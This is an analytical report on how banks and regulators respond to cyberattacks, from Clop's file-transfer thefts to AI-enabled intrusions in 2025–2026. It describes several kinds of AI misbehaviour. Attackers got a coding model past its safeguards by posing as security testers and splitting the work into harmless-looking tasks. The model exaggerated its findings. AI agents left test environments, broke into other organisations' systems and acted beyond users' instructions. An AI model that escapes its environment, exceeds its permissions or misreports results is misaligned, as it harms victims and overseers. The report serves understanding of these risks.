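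The scheme grew from 34 banks to about 160 participants, according to PYMNTS's *Sheltered Harbor Extends Data Security Solution to More Financial Businesses*. That is less than 2% of the number of US banks and credit unions, which is nearly 9,000, although some smaller banks may get similar protection from their technology suppliers. Sheltered Harbor still covers most customers, so its reach makes sense if the aim is to prevent a panic at a giant bank, but bankers had worried that an attack on a small bank could start a panic too. PYMNTS also reports that no participant has yet had to use its protected copy, so the scheme is untested in practice.

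### What went with speed?

Sectors might respond faster when somebody can compel them to, when a fix already exists, and when the firms that have to act bear the losses. The table compares the five cases on these points.

| | Bank websites | Chip cards | Pipelines | Brazilian payments | Sheltered Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Floods of traffic, almost weekly from September 2012 | Target, 2013; Home Depot, 2014 | Colonial, May 2021 | C&M, June 2025; Sinqia, August 2025 | Sony Pictures, November 2014 |
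| Who could compel change | Regulators, who issued only late guidance | Card networks, by contract | TSA | Central bank | Regulators, who left it voluntary |
| Ready-made fix | Filtering services | Chips, long in use abroad | Known practices, which each company had to adapt | A limit on transfers; nothing as simple for suppliers' security | None |
| Who bore the losses | The banks | Mostly card issuers until October 2015, then shops without chip terminals | Colonial, its customers and drivers | Institutions whose reserves the thieves took | No bank |
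| First measure beyond the victim | Within weeks | Deadline set in 2011 took effect 21 months after Target's disclosure | 20 days | 67 days after C&M, 7 after Sinqia | About two years |
| Wide adoption | Probably within a year, but no count exists | 26% of in-person spending in 2016 | All companies replied within about two months; real compliance unclear | Limit on transfers at once; accreditation still under way in early 2026 | About 72% of deposit accounts by 2025, but few institutions |
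| What attackers did next | Stopped in mid-2013, perhaps for political reasons | Moved partly to online fraud | Attacked other industries | Robbed more banks, apparently for smaller sums | No participant has needed its copy |

Authorities with the power to compel companies took a first measure quickly. TSA and Brazil's central bank both acted within ten weeks, faster than the card networks or the founders of Sheltered Harbor. But an order doesn't guarantee that companies will carry it out. The central bank could enforce its limit inside a system it ran, while TSA had to rely on reports from companies whose networks it didn't control. Compulsion also isn't always necessary, since banks that faced the traffic floods moved quickly without any order.

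Chip cards fit the pattern worst. The card networks could set the terms, the technology had worked abroad for years, and the breach cost Target more than $200 million, yet adoption was slower than the response to any of the other attacks on finance. The amount of equipment to be replaced probably affects speed more than whether the fix is ready. Brazil's limit required changing central systems and the filtering services required a contract for each bank, but chips required new cards for almost everyone and new terminals in millions of shops.

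The delay was partly due to who bore the losses. Few shops installed chip terminals while card issuers paid for most counterfeit fraud, and chip use rose about eightfold in the year after shops became liable. This is the best evidence in the five cases that incentives affect how quickly a sector hardens, because the same sector behaved differently before and after the change. It isn't conclusive, since shops had known the date for four years and many had probably planned to finish installing terminals around then anyway.

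Five cases are too few to separate these causes. They are also a biased sample, because each became well known partly for the measures that followed it. The ransomware attack on ICBC is excluded because no comparable sector-wide measure is known to have followed it. A fair test would cover all large attacks, including those after which nothing changed, and the average response would almost certainly be slower than the responses in the table.

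## Why do the same methods keep working?

Thieves reached Brazilian banks through one technology supplier in June 2025 and through another in August. Since late 2020, the criminal group Clop has used zero-day vulnerabilities in six business-software products to steal data in bulk from their users, each time threatening to publish the files unless the victims paid.

### Six products in under six years

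| Product | Thefts began | Maker's patch | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion File Transfer Appliance | December 2020 | In stages from December 2020 | About 100 |
| GoAnywhere | Late January 2023 | 7 February 2023 | About 130, by Clop's count |
| MOVEit | 27 May 2023 | 31 May 2023 | More than 2,700 |
| Cleo | Early December 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 66 threatened at first, more later |
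| Oracle E-Business Suite | By 9 August 2025 | 4 October 2025 | Dozens |
| PTC Windchill | Early June 2026 | From 18 June 2026 | Nearly 50, by Clop's count |

The first four products send large files between organisations, such as a payroll company's reports to its clients. The FBI and CISA (2023) named the Accellion and GoAnywhere thefts as forerunners of the MOVEit theft, and their advisory, *#StopRansomware*, reports Clop's claim that the GoAnywhere campaign took ten days. Oracle's product runs companies' accounts and other back-office work. The thieves were inside it about seven weeks before they sent their first demands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google: Clop Accessed "Significant Amount" of Data*, and Rapid7's *CVE-2025-61882* dates the patch to five days after those demands. Windchill stores product designs. Kapko's *The long tail of Clop's PTC hack is just beginning to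 emerge* (2026) reports that Clop usually goes quiet between campaigns and returns with tools built for the next product.

The MOVEit thefts did the most damage because so many victims had never used the software. Cybersecurity Dive counted 93 million people whose data the thefts had exposed by January 2024, and found that 84% of the affected organisations had lost data through a supplier. The other 430 or so lost it from their own servers. More than 2,000 MOVEit servers were open to the internet at the time, according to Censys' *A Chill in the Air*, so many of their owners may have lost nothing. Many organisations installed the patch before the thieves got to them, according to a senior CISA official quoted in Insurance Journal's *MOVEit Cyber Hack Spawned Around 600 Breaches but Isn't Done Yet* (2023). Other owners may have lost data without disclosing it.

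Flagstar Bank, a US lender, lost customers' data through the Accellion product in 2021. It lost data again in 2023 because Fiserv, which supplies technology to thousands of banks, used MOVEit. In August 2026, Clop listed Fiserv among the companies it claimed to have stolen from in its latest campaign. Fiserv told Reuters it had found no evidence that customer or banking data was compromised (*Hacking group claims mass data theft*, 2026).

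Customers had no patch to install, so the useful lessons were about limiting the loss. After Accellion, any company could have deleted files once the recipient had them, taken its transfer server off the open internet, and asked its suppliers which transfer product they used. Those steps would also have helped in the GoAnywhere, MOVEit and Cleo attacks. Deleting files doesn't work for Oracle's product or Windchill, which exist to store data, but taking those systems off the open internet would still help. Censys found fewer than 100 Windchill systems exposed in June 2026, but Clop still considered the product worth attacking.

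The software makers also had chances to learn. The MOVEit flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text. Programmers have known how to prevent this for more than two decades. Investigators later found signs that Clop had been testing ways into MOVEit since 2021, so a thorough review of the code after the GoAnywhere thefts might have found the flaw in time. Cleo patched a similar flaw in October 2024, but in December the thieves broke into systems that had the patch.

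In March 2026, PTC disclosed a critical flaw in Windchill, with no known attacks. Three months later, it disclosed the flaw that Clop used. PTC's *Customer & Partner Updates* (2026) records another critical flaw in August, and The Hacker News' *PTC Patches Critical Windchill and FlexPLM Flaw* (2026) reports one more in November. All four could let an outsider run code on the server. The later discoveries could mean that people had finally begun to search the product properly, which would be good news.

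Clop has repeatedly exploited one kind of weakness, moving from one product to the next. The group would probably have moved on even if no customer had hardened, because a zero-day loses much of its value once the product's maker knows about it. Fast patching after each campaign protected the product's remaining users but did not prevent the next campaign. If the thefts now stop, the reason may again have little to do with defenders. In September 2026 a rival group, ShinyHunters, claimed to have broken into Clop's own systems and taken key operational data, according to Palmer (2026), in *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop*.

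### When one bank's defences depend on another's

Flagstar could not have prevented its 2023 loss by working on its own systems. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analyse what this kind of dependence does to the incentive to spend money on protection. Their main example is an airline that can screen the bags it checks in but not those that arrive from other airlines' flights. The same model can describe two connected banks, each of which decides whether to harden. It uses four quantities:

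- c is the cost of hardening.
- p is the chance of a direct break-in at a bank that has not hardened.
- q is the chance of a break-in through the other bank, if the other bank has not hardened.
- L is the loss from a break-in.

Hardening eliminates a bank's direct risk but doesn't reduce its risk from the other bank. Suppose L = 100 and c = 8, both in millions of dollars, and p = 0.10 and q = 0.30. The table gives each bank's expected cost, including its spending on hardening.

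| | Bank B hardens | Bank B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A hardens** | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 38, B: 10 |
| **Bank A does not** | A: 10, B: 38 | A: 37, B: 37 |

If B has hardened, A can spend 8 to avoid an expected loss of pL = 10, so A hardens. If B has not, A still faces an expected loss of 30 through B. Hardening then costs A 38 in total, while doing nothing costs 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. The 0.9 is there because the model counts a single loss, so a break-in through B adds nothing in the 10% of cases where thieves have already entered A directly. In general, A hardens if

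c < pL when B has hardened, and c < pL(1 − q) when B has not.

Hardening here costs 8, which is between the thresholds of 7 and 10. Either both banks harden or neither does, and each outcome is stable because neither bank gains by changing its decision alone. Hardening together would cost each bank 8 instead of 37, but a bank that expects the other to do nothing has no reason to harden.

A public attack could break this deadlock by making the banks think a direct break-in is more likely. If they raise their estimate of its probability, p, to 0.12, the lower threshold rises to 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, and each bank gains from hardening whatever the other does. If they raise it only to 0.11, the threshold is 7.7 and the deadlock remains. The estimate has to exceed about 0.114 to break the deadlock.

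One attack may not change a careful estimate even that much. If 1,000 similar banks each have a 10% chance of being broken into in a year, about 100 break-ins a year would be normal, and it would take around 15 more to reach the tipping point. A single attack can have a larger effect if it reveals that banks had underestimated the danger, for instance because nobody knew the method worked. It could also have a similar effect by raising their estimate of L.

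But news of an attack through a supplier or another bank can have the opposite effect, making it look less worthwhile for a bank to protect only its own systems. If the banks raise their estimates of p to 0.12 and of q from 0.30 to 0.34, the lower threshold is 12 × 0.66 = 7.92, and hardening alone no longer pays.

Adding more banks can make the problem worse. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline model, the lower threshold would settle at about 7.4 with these numbers, however many airlines were added, because a dangerous bag can end up on only one other airline. But an intruder in a computer network can go from one machine to all the others. If a bank had ten unhardened neighbours, each with a separate 30% chance of passing an intruder on, the threshold would be 10 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.28, and almost no security measure would be cheap enough to meet it.

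Differences between banks can encourage or discourage hardening. If hardening costs B only 6, B will harden whatever A does, and A, with its cost of 8, will follow. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out the conditions under which a few such decisions tip a whole group. If hardening instead costs B 11, perhaps because B is small and runs old systems, B will never do it voluntarily. Then A won't either, although it would have if B had. A rule that compels B to harden would therefore improve A's defences too. SWIFT's compulsory controls may have worked partly this way.

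The simple version of the model leaves out that attackers choose their targets. Kunreuther and Heal treat p and q as fixed, though they note that terrorists might respond to new security measures. If thieves look for the weakest bank, each bank that hardens raises the danger to those that haven't, which gives them more reason to harden too. The model also assumes that each bank knows all four numbers, but real banks have to estimate them, largely from what has happened to other banks.

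### Learning from failures and near misses

Banks can learn from one another's troubles, at least financial ones. *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) examined whether the troubles of US commercial banks and thrifts (savings institutions) helped other banks survive. Troubles in a bank's local market helped it more than distant ones did. Near-failures of other banks also helped more than outright failures, whereas near-failures and failures of thrifts were equally useful. Banks' near-failures may have helped more because a bank that recovers can show others the remedy as well as the mistake.

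For cyberattacks, "local" may depend more on shared software than on geography. A bank in Ohio can learn more from an attack on a bank in Singapore that uses the same remote-access gateway than from an attack on a neighboring bank with different equipment. But the two banks may not know they share a product, and competitors in the same town can observe a bank's bad loans more easily than its login system.

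Experiments on individuals give a less hopeful result. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. The danger worried them less, even if they hadn't lowered their numerical estimate of it.

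These results seem to conflict with Kim and Miner's, since banks learned most from near-failures and Dillon and Tinsley's participants learned the wrong lesson from near misses. But a bank that nearly fails has usually lost a lot of money in public, whereas the near miss in the experiments ended well, so the manager's mistake had no visible consequences. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) summarises later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin that helps reconcile the findings. People underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but take more precautions when they see it as one that almost did.

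Most cyberattacks that become public can be read as evidence either that defences work or that they don't. The New York Fed held back most of the payment orders in the Bangladesh Bank theft, which might reassure a banker who doesn't know how much luck was involved. After the Windchill thefts, Philips said it had contained an attempted compromise, and the payments and restaurant-software company Toast reported limited effects. Such statements may be accurate, but they also encourage peers to conclude that existing defences are good enough.

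Victims may not learn much from surviving an attack either. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, found that US banks learned from their own successes and recoveries only after they had accumulated a certain amount of such experience. If the same is true of cyberattacks, a bank will learn less from its first recovery than from its third.

Peers also see a misleading sample of outcomes. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argues that managers learn mainly from organisations that have survived, and so form false beliefs about which practices work. Suppose 100 banks leave out a security control, which gives each a 10% chance of a break-in every year. After three years, about 73 will have had no break-in. A manager will see many banks that saved the money without harm, and the control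 will seem even less necessary if some of the other 27 kept their losses private.

### Staff, old systems and secrecy

A bank may understand an attack and still lack the people to act on it. Organisations already fail to fix most of the flaws that attackers are known to be using, so any work prompted by another company's breach adds to an existing backlog. Responding to a single flaw can also take weeks. PTC began issuing patches for Windchill on 18 June 2026, but customers with some versions had to wait longer, and the company was still adding to its list of warning signs in July.

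Some of that work was useful only briefly. PTC published 12 internet addresses connected with the attacks, and Censys saw services on those machines appear and vanish, in some cases within a day. Blocking an address is the quickest way for one company to learn from an attack on another, but attackers can replace an address almost as quickly.

Old systems raise the cost of hardening, c in the model. Accellion's file-transfer product was about 20 years old when Clop attacked it, and the company had spent years urging customers to move to a newer one. To replace a product that still worked, a customer would have had to test every connection with its partners and retrain its staff. Banks face the same choice with much larger systems that handle accounts and payments. Aldasoro and colleagues add that long supply chains and layers of interlocking software make financial systems hard to patch and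 monitor, so even a bank that wants to upgrade may not be able to change one part without risking an outage in another.

Secrecy keeps peers from learning what went wrong. Two months after disclosing the Windchill flaw, PTC had not said how it first learned of the attacks, when they began, or how many customers the thieves had reached, according to Kapko. The victims have little reason to publish their own accounts. A detailed account could help customers sue them, and a company that pays Clop's extortion demand hopes to keep its name off the group's website.

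Other companies then learn the name of the product but not which safeguard failed. They can patch Windchill, but they can't tell whether the victims who suffered little damage had encrypted their data, noticed the intruders early, or been lucky. Without that information, they have little basis for deciding how to protect the next product.

### From banks to cryptocurrency

North Korean thieves, whom investigators blame for the Bangladesh Bank theft, later found a richer source of money in cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange may protect hundreds of millions of dollars with a few digital keys. Once a thief moves the coins, there is no correspondent bank to question the payment and usually no way to reverse it.

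In March 2022 North Korean hackers took about $620 million from Ronin, a network that served an online game. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, some 18 times what the Bangladesh thieves took. Bybit required several people to approve any transfer from the wallet that held the money. The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transfers. The staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the thieves control of the wallet.

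The technology at Bybit was new, but the staff relied on a record that the intruders controlled, as staff in Dhaka had nine years earlier. A bank that had learned only to protect its SWIFT terminal would not have recognised the danger there. It might have if it had also learned to confirm large payments on a separate device.

The thefts continued in 2026. On 1 April thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. They had spent months posing as a trading firm and had gone to conferences, where they met people who worked on the platform. On 18 April another group of thieves took about $290 million from KelpDAO, whose link between cryptocurrency networks relied on a single verifier to confirm transfers. The thieves fed that verifier false information. Investigators connected both thefts to North Korea.

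SWIFT's rules probably encouraged these thieves to move from banks to cryptocurrency by strengthening bank defences, but they are unlikely to be the whole reason. North Korean groups were already attacking South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, before banks had to comply with any of the SWIFT controls, and thieves were still robbing banks through SWIFT in 2018 and 2019. The rising value of cryptocurrency would have attracted them anyway.

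Even if they were, the move would be a partial success for the banks. The thieves changed targets because the old one had become less profitable, and from 2021 SWIFT's users reported no fraudulent messages for at least two years. Changing targets also takes attackers time, since they have to learn new systems and find new ways to launder the money. The shift of US card fraud from shops to online payments was a weaker success, because the thieves stayed within the same payment system and total fraud fell only slightly.

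The amounts stolen since then complicate this defence. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that North Korean groups stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, far more than they are known to have taken from banks in any year. It would be unfair to blame that total on the banks' hardening, because much of the money would have been there to steal anyway. But the thieves kept their skills and gained the funds to develop them, so the banks are safer only while cryptocurrency companies remain easier to rob.

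Whether finance as a whole hardened depends on whether the sector includes cryptocurrency exchanges. If it does, its most exposed members were still losing enormous sums nine years after the Bangladesh theft. The sector's boundary is also becoming less clear as more banks offer to hold cryptocurrency for their customers. These banks would hold the kind of asset the thieves moved on to stealing, and they may depend on outside wallet software, as Bybit did.

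## What have AI-enabled attacks done so far, and have they hit finance?

The best AI models can now take over a well-defended test network in a day or less, whereas the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank spent nearly a year inside its network before sending any payment orders. Attackers have started to use AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little human help. In October 2026, South Korean authorities said that such agents had probably broken into several of the country's banks. The intruders copied customers' personal details, which did far less damage than the big thefts through SWIFT or from cryptocurrency exchanges.

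### Three things that people call AI attacks

In some attacks, people do most of the work and use AI for parts of it, such as writing a convincing email in a language they don't speak. In others, people choose the targets and AI does most of the rest. AI agents have also entered systems that nobody told them to attack.

These cases call for different responses. If AI only helps human attackers, a bank mostly faces more of the attacks it already knows. If AI runs the attack, a criminal group can attack fifty banks at once instead of two without adding staff. If an agent exceeds its instructions, there may be no criminal to catch, and the company that built or ran the agent has to fix the fault. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman,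 2026) treats this as a warning to the industry.

AI has been helping human thieves for several years. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent thieves about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Humans planned the fraud and collected the money.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites Verizon's figures on 793 attackers whom Anthropic caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker asked for help with about 15 different techniques, and the most active asked for help with 40 to 50, enough to cover a whole attack. But Verizon concluded that AI mainly let attackers use familiar methods faster and on a larger scale. The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch, so it may miss the most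 careful attackers.

### How well AI can attack a network

Aldasoro and colleagues explain that hacking suits these models because an attack follows a sequence of known steps, and each step produces text that a model can read, such as an error message or a system log. This text shows at once whether the step worked, so the model can try something else if it didn't. Defenders can use the same feedback to look for flaws in their own systems.

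The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability in two ways. It sets short problems in which a model has to find and exploit one planted flaw to retrieve hidden text. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to link many steps, as an attacker stealing from a bank would.

| AISI test | What the model faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level problems, spring 2026 | One planted flaw at a time | Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, GPT-5.5 71.4% |
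| The Last Ones, spring 2026 | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview took it over in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, spring 2026 | A second weakly defended network | Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | A hardened network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt; GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

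The scores on the expert problems are too close to rank the two models. The network takeovers mattered more, because The Last Ones takes 32 steps and no earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview's range figures come from a newer version than the one AISI first tested. AISI notes that a model can improve noticeably between releases, so a bank that watches only for new product names may miss a change in the threat.

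The spring tests were easy in important ways. The models started with a foothold inside the network, so they didn't have to break in. The news site The Decoder reported that AISI itself had cautioned that the ranges had no active defenders or security tools, and that models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. A bank could reasonably have argued in April that its own network was nothing like The Last Ones.

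That reply is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved Zero Energy, a test network that followed many of the practices security experts recommend. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) adds that they found routes through the network that its designers had not built in. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

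Models have been less successful on other tests. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), more than double the 34 (15%) that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved.

AISI had switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't show what a criminal could get from the public versions. But anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that this Chinese model, which became downloadable in November, matches an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Neither could complete AISI's hardest range. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, a downloadable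 model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

### What an attack costs

In July 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge by. At the time, that many tokens cost $5,000–10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50–100 with cheaper ones.

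These figures are for one attempt, which may fail. The average cost of a success is

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

At a 60% success rate on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would cost about $8,300–16,700 per success. A cheaper model at $50 per attempt saves money only if it can finish the attack.

GPT-6.2 Astra has already made these estimates out of date. According to Constantin, its median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attempt with GPT-6.2 Astra therefore cost 30 to 60 times less than the estimate for Mythos Preview, and every attempt succeeded, even though the network was harder.

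Cheap attacks matter mainly because they let criminals try many targets. Robbing one rich target was already affordable. For example, the login behind the C&M theft in Brazil reportedly sold for less than $3,000. With $10,000, a group could pay for one or two attempts with Mythos Preview, based on the July estimate, or about 60 with GPT-6.2 Astra at its median cost. At the lower price, it could afford to attack small banks and payment companies that would not have repaid the work of a skilled human team.

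### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what Mengesha and colleagues call the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran with minimal human intervention. A state-sponsored group, which Anthropic identified as Chinese, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies.

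The attackers told the model that it was working for a security firm testing a client's defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work, from searching for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at only a few points, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking in. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

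Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether a bank was among them. Banks learned from its account that such an attack was possible, but Anthropic published few technical details that others could use to check the account or to look for the same intruders in their own networks.

### Korean banks in October 2026

The attacks on South Korea's financial sector came to light on 30 September 2026. By 6 October they had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Smalley calls the attacks the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By 14 October the attacks had hit 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose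 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The victims included four banks, four savings banks, electronic payment providers and cryptocurrency businesses.

Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). The intruders obtained names, phone numbers and national identity numbers, and in Shinhan's case incomes and loan limits. Regulators found no sign that the intruders had taken account or card numbers. By comparison, a breach at the shopping company Coupang the year before had affected 33 million people.

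Two other banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected attempts but found no leak. The attackers avoided the banks' core systems and came in through supporting networks with weaker security. The thieves at Target also used an indirect route. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, attributes the breaches to apparent failures of ordinary security. One of the Korean experts Lee interviewed suggested that the attackers might have been testing for weaknesses before a larger attack, but this is speculation.

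The evidence that AI ran the attacks is indirect. Investigators reportedly found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that automates the search for flaws and finds possible routes into a network. Security teams use such tools to test their own defences. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told Lee that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale, but these had taken days. President Lee Jae Myung said only that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. A week later, regulators still described the use of AI as suspected and did not know whether one group was responsible.

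Traces of ARTEX suggest that somebody used it, but they don't show how much it did by itself. Speed alone is also weak evidence that AI did the work. Clop says its GoAnywhere thefts also took only days, and they happened before AI agents could do such work. Every victim of those thefts used the same flawed product, so Lim's argument is stronger if the Korean firms had different weaknesses.

Many Korean firms had weak security, regardless of what carried out the attacks. By 8 October, regulators had inspected 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 (23.4%). Common problems included missing patches, unsupported software and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. AISI's Zero Energy network was probably better defended than some of these firms, so a model would not need to be as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra to break into them.

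The inspections also give some evidence on whether firms learn from attacks on their peers. The Korean card company Lotte Card had a massive breach in 2025, and regulators repeatedly told other firms to check their systems. Almost a quarter of the inspected firms still had deficiencies. Park reports that a senior official at the Financial Services Commission, the main regulator, called it "deeply troubling" that firms still did not meet basic requirements. We can't tell how much firms had improved, because we have no comparable figure from before the breach.

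Some customers may have moved their money. Demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell about 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Fixed-term deposits also fell, after five months of growth. The timing suggests a link to the breaches, but deposits also move at the end of a quarter for reasons unrelated to security.

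### Unauthorised payments in India

The Korean reports describe stolen data, but attacks in India moved money. In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks were triggering unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The attackers abused business procedures that the firms trusted. This weakness is not new, as the thieves in Bangladesh and Brazil had also sent their orders through approved channels. The term "AI-assisted" suggests that people still directed the attacks in India.

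### Agents inside US customers' accounts

*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported on 22 October 2026 that large American banks had found AI agents active in their customers' accounts. Some commentators counted this as another attack. *U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents* (Marcus, 2026) listed it with a hack of refrigeration systems in France that agents may have helped carry out, and with a wave of cyberattacks in Japan.

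In most of the US cases, however, the customers had given the agents access. A customer who wants an AI assistant to pay bills or track spending may give it a username and password. This breaks most banks' rules, which require people to log in themselves, but nobody has stolen the password or got past a defence. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes Mills as saying that this kind of sharing explained "a lot of cases". Customers have long connected budgeting programs such as Quicken to their accounts, although banks usually let those programs only read information.

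An agent with the customer's own login can do much more, including sending money if the customer has allowed it to. Some of the agents Mills describes phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. These cases are more worrying, but the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. An agent may also look independent to a bank that can't see what its user asked for. A customer who says "find me a better savings rate" may not expect the agent to phone the bank, but the call could still be a reasonable way to carry out the request.

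Bank executives told Mills that they often can't distinguish an agent the customer has authorised from one that got in without permission. A thief with a stolen password could exploit this. If thousands of customers let agents into their accounts, a criminal's agent will be harder to notice, because automated activity will no longer be unusual. Several banks have begun to restrict outside agents, which would make any that remain easier to notice.

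### Why nobody has a reliable count

No public source gives a full count of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell from the evidence whether breaches from such attacks had become more common at firms with at least 1,000 employees. The closest figures come from Verizon, which counts breaches of every kind.

| Financial and insurance firms | Verizon's 2025 report | Verizon's 2026 report |
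|---|---|---|
| Period covered | November 2023 – October 2024 | November 2024 – October 2025 |
| Confirmed breaches | 927 | 1,300 |
| At firms known to have 1,000 or more employees | 117 | 50 |
| At firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |

Verizon's count of breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while its count for the whole sector rose by 40%. The fall is probably noise. Verizon did not know the firm's size in about 70% of cases in either year, and if 67 of the 892 such cases in the later report were at large firms, the two years' counts would be equal. The organisations that send Verizon their records also change from year to year. Both periods ended before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign and long before the Korean attacks.

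Like other breach counts, these records leave out most failed attacks. At large financial firms, confirmed breaches made up about 87% of recorded incidents in the first period and 96% in the second, which is too high to be the share of attacks that succeed.

Databases of AI incidents have the opposite problem, because they rely mainly on news reports. For the same two years, Mengesha and colleagues found one matching entry in the first year and two in the second in the AI Incident Database, and three and then four in a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With so few entries, one widely reported attack can look like a trend.

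The answer also depends on how much AI an attack must involve. Mengesha and colleagues count any use of AI by the attacker, and assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks on finance meet that definition. If AI must do a substantial part of the work, the Korean case is one of very few public candidates. Counting automated attacks would not show how many used AI, because attacks can spread automatically without it, as WannaCry did around the world in 2017.

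Even a careful victim may not know whether AI was involved. A bank's logs record which commands ran and when, but a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. A well-written deceptive email could come from a model or from a fluent criminal. Investigators can look for traces of a tool such as ARTEX, or for an intruder that works too fast for a human, but ordinary scripts are fast too. An attacker can also delete the traces, slow the agent down, or leave false clues. In Korea, investigators linked 33 internet addresses to at least 12 countries, but could learn little from this about who was behind the attacks. Lim warned against blaming China just because the tool was in Chinese.

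Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers used its service, where it could read their instructions. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had that record. As open-weight models improve, attackers will have less need to use a service whose provider can monitor them. Regulators could ask every breached bank whether the attackers used AI, and Mengesha and colleagues think authorities may already hold enough reports to estimate a trend. But a bank that has only its own logs often won't know.

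## How did banks and regulators respond to the AI warnings of 2026?

Banks had a public warning almost six months before the Korean breaches became known. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that took over AISI's weakly defended test networks that spring. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year, so it gave access only to selected partners.

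The months from April to September therefore show how a sector behaves when somebody has demonstrated a danger but no disaster has followed. The banks' actions after September are harder to interpret, because the banks could also have been reacting to the attacks in Korea.

### Who could use the model

Anthropic (2026) called the restricted release Project Glasswing and intended it to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as capable. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 12 founding organisations. Most of the others were technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. About 50 partners had access at first, and on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. The company also promised access to British financial institutions, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project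 Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*.

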